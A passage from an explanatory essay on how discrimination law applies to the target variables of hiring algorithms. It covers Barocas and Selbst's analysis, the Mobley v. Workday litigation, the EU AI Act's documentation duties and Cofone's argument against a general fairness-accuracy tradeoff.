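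A target that correlates with race or sex is not illegal for that reason alone. Passi and Barocas explain that an employer can rationally want a quality that is unevenly distributed. They identify two cases in which the employer could be liable. In one, the employer deliberately chooses a target as a stand-in for a protected trait. For example, an employer who wanted to avoid older workers could predict which applicants will still be on staff in 30 years. This would be disparate treatment, but hard to prove, because the target looks like an ordinary interest in loyalty.

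In the other case, the employer has a sound business aim, but a different target would serve it at least as well and do less harm. Suppose a shop trains a model on monthly sales, and the model selects 30% of male applicants and 18% of women, mainly because more of the women in the shop's records worked part-time. The women's rate is 60% of the men's, and federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. A model trained on sales per hour selects 26% of men and 24% of women, a ratio of 92%. If the people it selects bring in as much money per dollar of wages as those the first model selects, the shop could have avoided most of the harm at no cost.

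Barocas and Selbst expect deliberate stand-ins to be rare, since prejudiced employers are already hard to catch and have little need for such a complicated method. They consider unintentional discrimination the more pressing problem because it is probably much more common and easier to overlook.

### What an employer has to prove

In a disparate impact case, the person suing must first show that a practice affects one group much more than another. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

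At the second stage, the first issue is whether the target matters for the job. Barocas and Selbst argue that an employer whose target is irrelevant to the job should lose at this point, however well the model predicts it. For example, a company could hardly defend punctuality as a target for people who choose their own hours.

The employer must then show that the model works. Under federal guidelines on employee selection, as Barocas and Selbst described them in 2015, the evidence depends on the target:

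- If the model predicts job performance directly, the employer needs data showing that its scores correlate with important parts of the job.
- If it predicts a human trait such as honesty, the employer needs evidence for two links, from the scores to the trait and from the trait to important work behavior.

Courts disagree about how strong the evidence has to be, but a test need not be perfect. Barocas and Selbst stress statistical significance, which a large employer can easily show. With records on 10,000 people, a correlation of 0.02 is significant at the usual 5% level, although it explains only 0.04% of the variation in performance.

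Barocas and Selbst also warn that a model can pass such tests when the performance ratings are themselves biased. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). A paper mill had defended its employment tests by comparing workers' scores with their supervisors' rankings. The Court objected that nobody could tell which standards of job performance the supervisors had applied. An employer that uses vague ratings as its target could face the same objection.

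Arguing that an employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative seems a good way to challenge a badly chosen target, but Barocas and Selbst see two practical obstacles. The person suing may be able to show that a model excludes too many women without being able to find out why, which makes it hard to propose an alternative. Many employers also buy their software and cannot change it, so a court may not accept that they "refused" to use something better.

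The result can also depend on how the employer describes its goal. If the shop says it wants people who sell a lot each month, no other target will serve that goal as well as monthly sales, so a court that accepts the target as the goal has nearly decided the case. Sales per hour becomes a serious alternative if the shop says it wants profitable staff.

### The federal retreat and Mobley v. Workday

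In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. In September, the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to close its pending disparate impact complaints by the end of the month. An applicant who suspects that a hiring model has an unfair target can therefore expect little help from the commission, which used to investigate such cases.

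The order did not change Title VII, where Congress codified the disparate impact rules in 1991. Applicants can still sue, but they have to pay for their own lawyers and experts, or find lawyers willing to risk going unpaid. This burden matters more for hiring models than for most employment practices, because an applicant usually sees only a rejection and cannot tell what the software predicted.

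Some states have moved in the opposite direction. California's rules on automated hiring systems, which took effect in October 2025, make clear that the state's discrimination law covers them. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a stand-in for protected groups. The Illinois rule could affect tenure models like those described above, since a zip code is an easy way to estimate a commute.

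The best-known private suit is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells software that many large companies use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). Workday denies the claims and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

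In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acts as an agent of the employers that use its software. In May 2025, she let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so they could join the age claim. *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports that she again refused to dismiss claims against the company in June 2026. These included claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act, according to *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* (Morgan, 2026).

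Workday, which is based in California, argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge found the argument "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of all 50 states and other countries.

The agency ruling could remove one of the obstacles that Barocas and Selbst described. An employer may be unable to change the target of software it buys, but the seller can. If courts hold the seller liable, a plaintiff can demand a better target from the company that can supply one. But these rulings only allow the claims to go forward. They do not decide whether the software discriminated, or whether any unequal results came from its target, its features or the employers' own settings.

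### What the EU's AI Act requires in writing

The European Union's AI Act classes systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk, and requires their developers to explain some of the choices that American applicants have to uncover in court. Article 10 requires developers to address the assumptions behind their data, in particular about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent", and to examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the main design choices, the reasons for them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for".

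The developer of a model trained on managers' ratings might have to write that the label records a rating of at least four out of five, and that the company assumes these ratings measure job performance equally well for men and women. Few developers write this down unless they are required to. Once it is written, an inspector could ask for the evidence behind it.

The duty does not stop a developer from choosing a poor target and documenting it accurately, because neither passage requires the best available target. The documentation goes to regulators on request, so a rejected applicant will not normally see it. The duty falls mainly on the system's developer, and on an employer only if it builds its own system.

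These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them to December 2, 2027 for hiring systems. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A system already on the market by December 2, 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

Until then, European applicants can rely on older laws against indirect discrimination. These prohibit a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. They apply to a hiring target much as disparate impact law does, and applicants have similar trouble finding out what the target was.

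### The employer's case for discretion

Employers have good reasons to want to choose the target themselves. They bear the losses from a bad hire, and they know whether their business depends more on experienced staff or on quick sales. Two shops that sell the same goods may reasonably want different people. A judge who picked the target would be choosing a business strategy without bearing the losses if it failed.

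Strict rules could also make employers fear a lawsuit over every target and go back to interviews and hunches, which leave no record that anyone can test. Barocas and Selbst share some of this concern. They think data mining can reduce discrimination by replacing individual bias with evidence, and that requiring every model to test only for the minimum needed to do a job would "all but halt" its use.

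*Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, an article in the *South Carolina Law Review*, proposes a middle course in which a selection tool would be valid if it reflected the essential and important functions of the particular job. The employer would identify those functions through a proper job analysis and could decide how much weight to give each one, but could not use punctuality for every job just because the time clock records it.

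How much discretion seems right also depends on the purpose of disparate impact law, which *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) describes as widely disputed. On one view, the law helps to expose hidden prejudice, so an employer that chose its target honestly has a strong defense. Another view holds that practices that disproportionately affect long-subordinated groups need a good justification, whatever the employer's motives. On that view, an honest employer still has to explain why it kept monthly sales as its target when sales per hour would have worked as well.

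The case for letting employers choose is strongest when they are deciding what they value in staff, and much weaker when they are deciding how to measure it. A company may decide that it wants staff who stay for five years, but a biased rating is still inaccurate if the company decides to use it.

### Whether a fairer target costs accuracy

Cofone, a law professor at Oxford, argues in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (2025) that there is no general tradeoff between a hiring model's fairness and its accuracy, because accuracy always means accuracy at predicting a chosen target. Many people assume that making a hiring model fairer will make it less accurate, and Cofone finds similar statements from Google, the US defense research agency DARPA and researchers in several fields. Personnel psychologists call this the diversity–validity dilemma, because the assessments that best predict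 performance also tend to exclude the most minority applicants.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for jobs. If the employer hired them all, managers would rate 40 people from group A and 20 from group B as good. One program selects only those 60 people, and another selects them plus 20 more from group B.

| Program | Selected from A and B | Accuracy if the ratings are right | Accuracy if managers would underrate the 20 extra people |
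|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ratings | 40 and 20 | 100% | 90% |
| Selects equal numbers | 40 and 40 | 90% | 100% |

An employer that tests both programs against ratings will see the third column and conclude that equal selection lowers accuracy by ten points, but if the 20 extra people would do good work, it raises accuracy by ten points. To find out which column is correct, the employer would need a separate measure, such as sales figures or error counts for people with different ratings.

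The example supports Cofone's claim that a tradeoff is not inevitable, but it also shows that one can occur. If the ratings are accurate, perhaps because group B has had less access to training, equal selection means hiring 20 people who will struggle. Cofone accepts that tradeoffs may sometimes arise and proposes a test for identifying them.

Cofone also argues that fairness and accuracy cannot conflict under several definitions of fairness, because those definitions already include accuracy. One of them, equal opportunity, requires a model to select the same share of qualified applicants from every group. The argument goes too far, because developers can meet this definition by making a model less accurate overall. If a model selects 80% of the qualified applicants in one group and 60% in another, they can make it worse for the first group until it selects 60% there too.

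Developers can usually reduce unfairness somewhat without changing the target. Cofone cites work by Emily Black and colleagues, who point out that many models can reach the same accuracy on the same target while treating groups differently. An employer can therefore look for a less discriminatory model before considering a new target.

Cofone thinks the harder tradeoff is often between a meaningful target and one with enough data. A company may have hired only 30 people for a job, which is too few to train a model on their performance. It can instead use records from all its jobs, or from the same job at other companies, and get thousands of examples, but they are less informative about the work it is hiring for.
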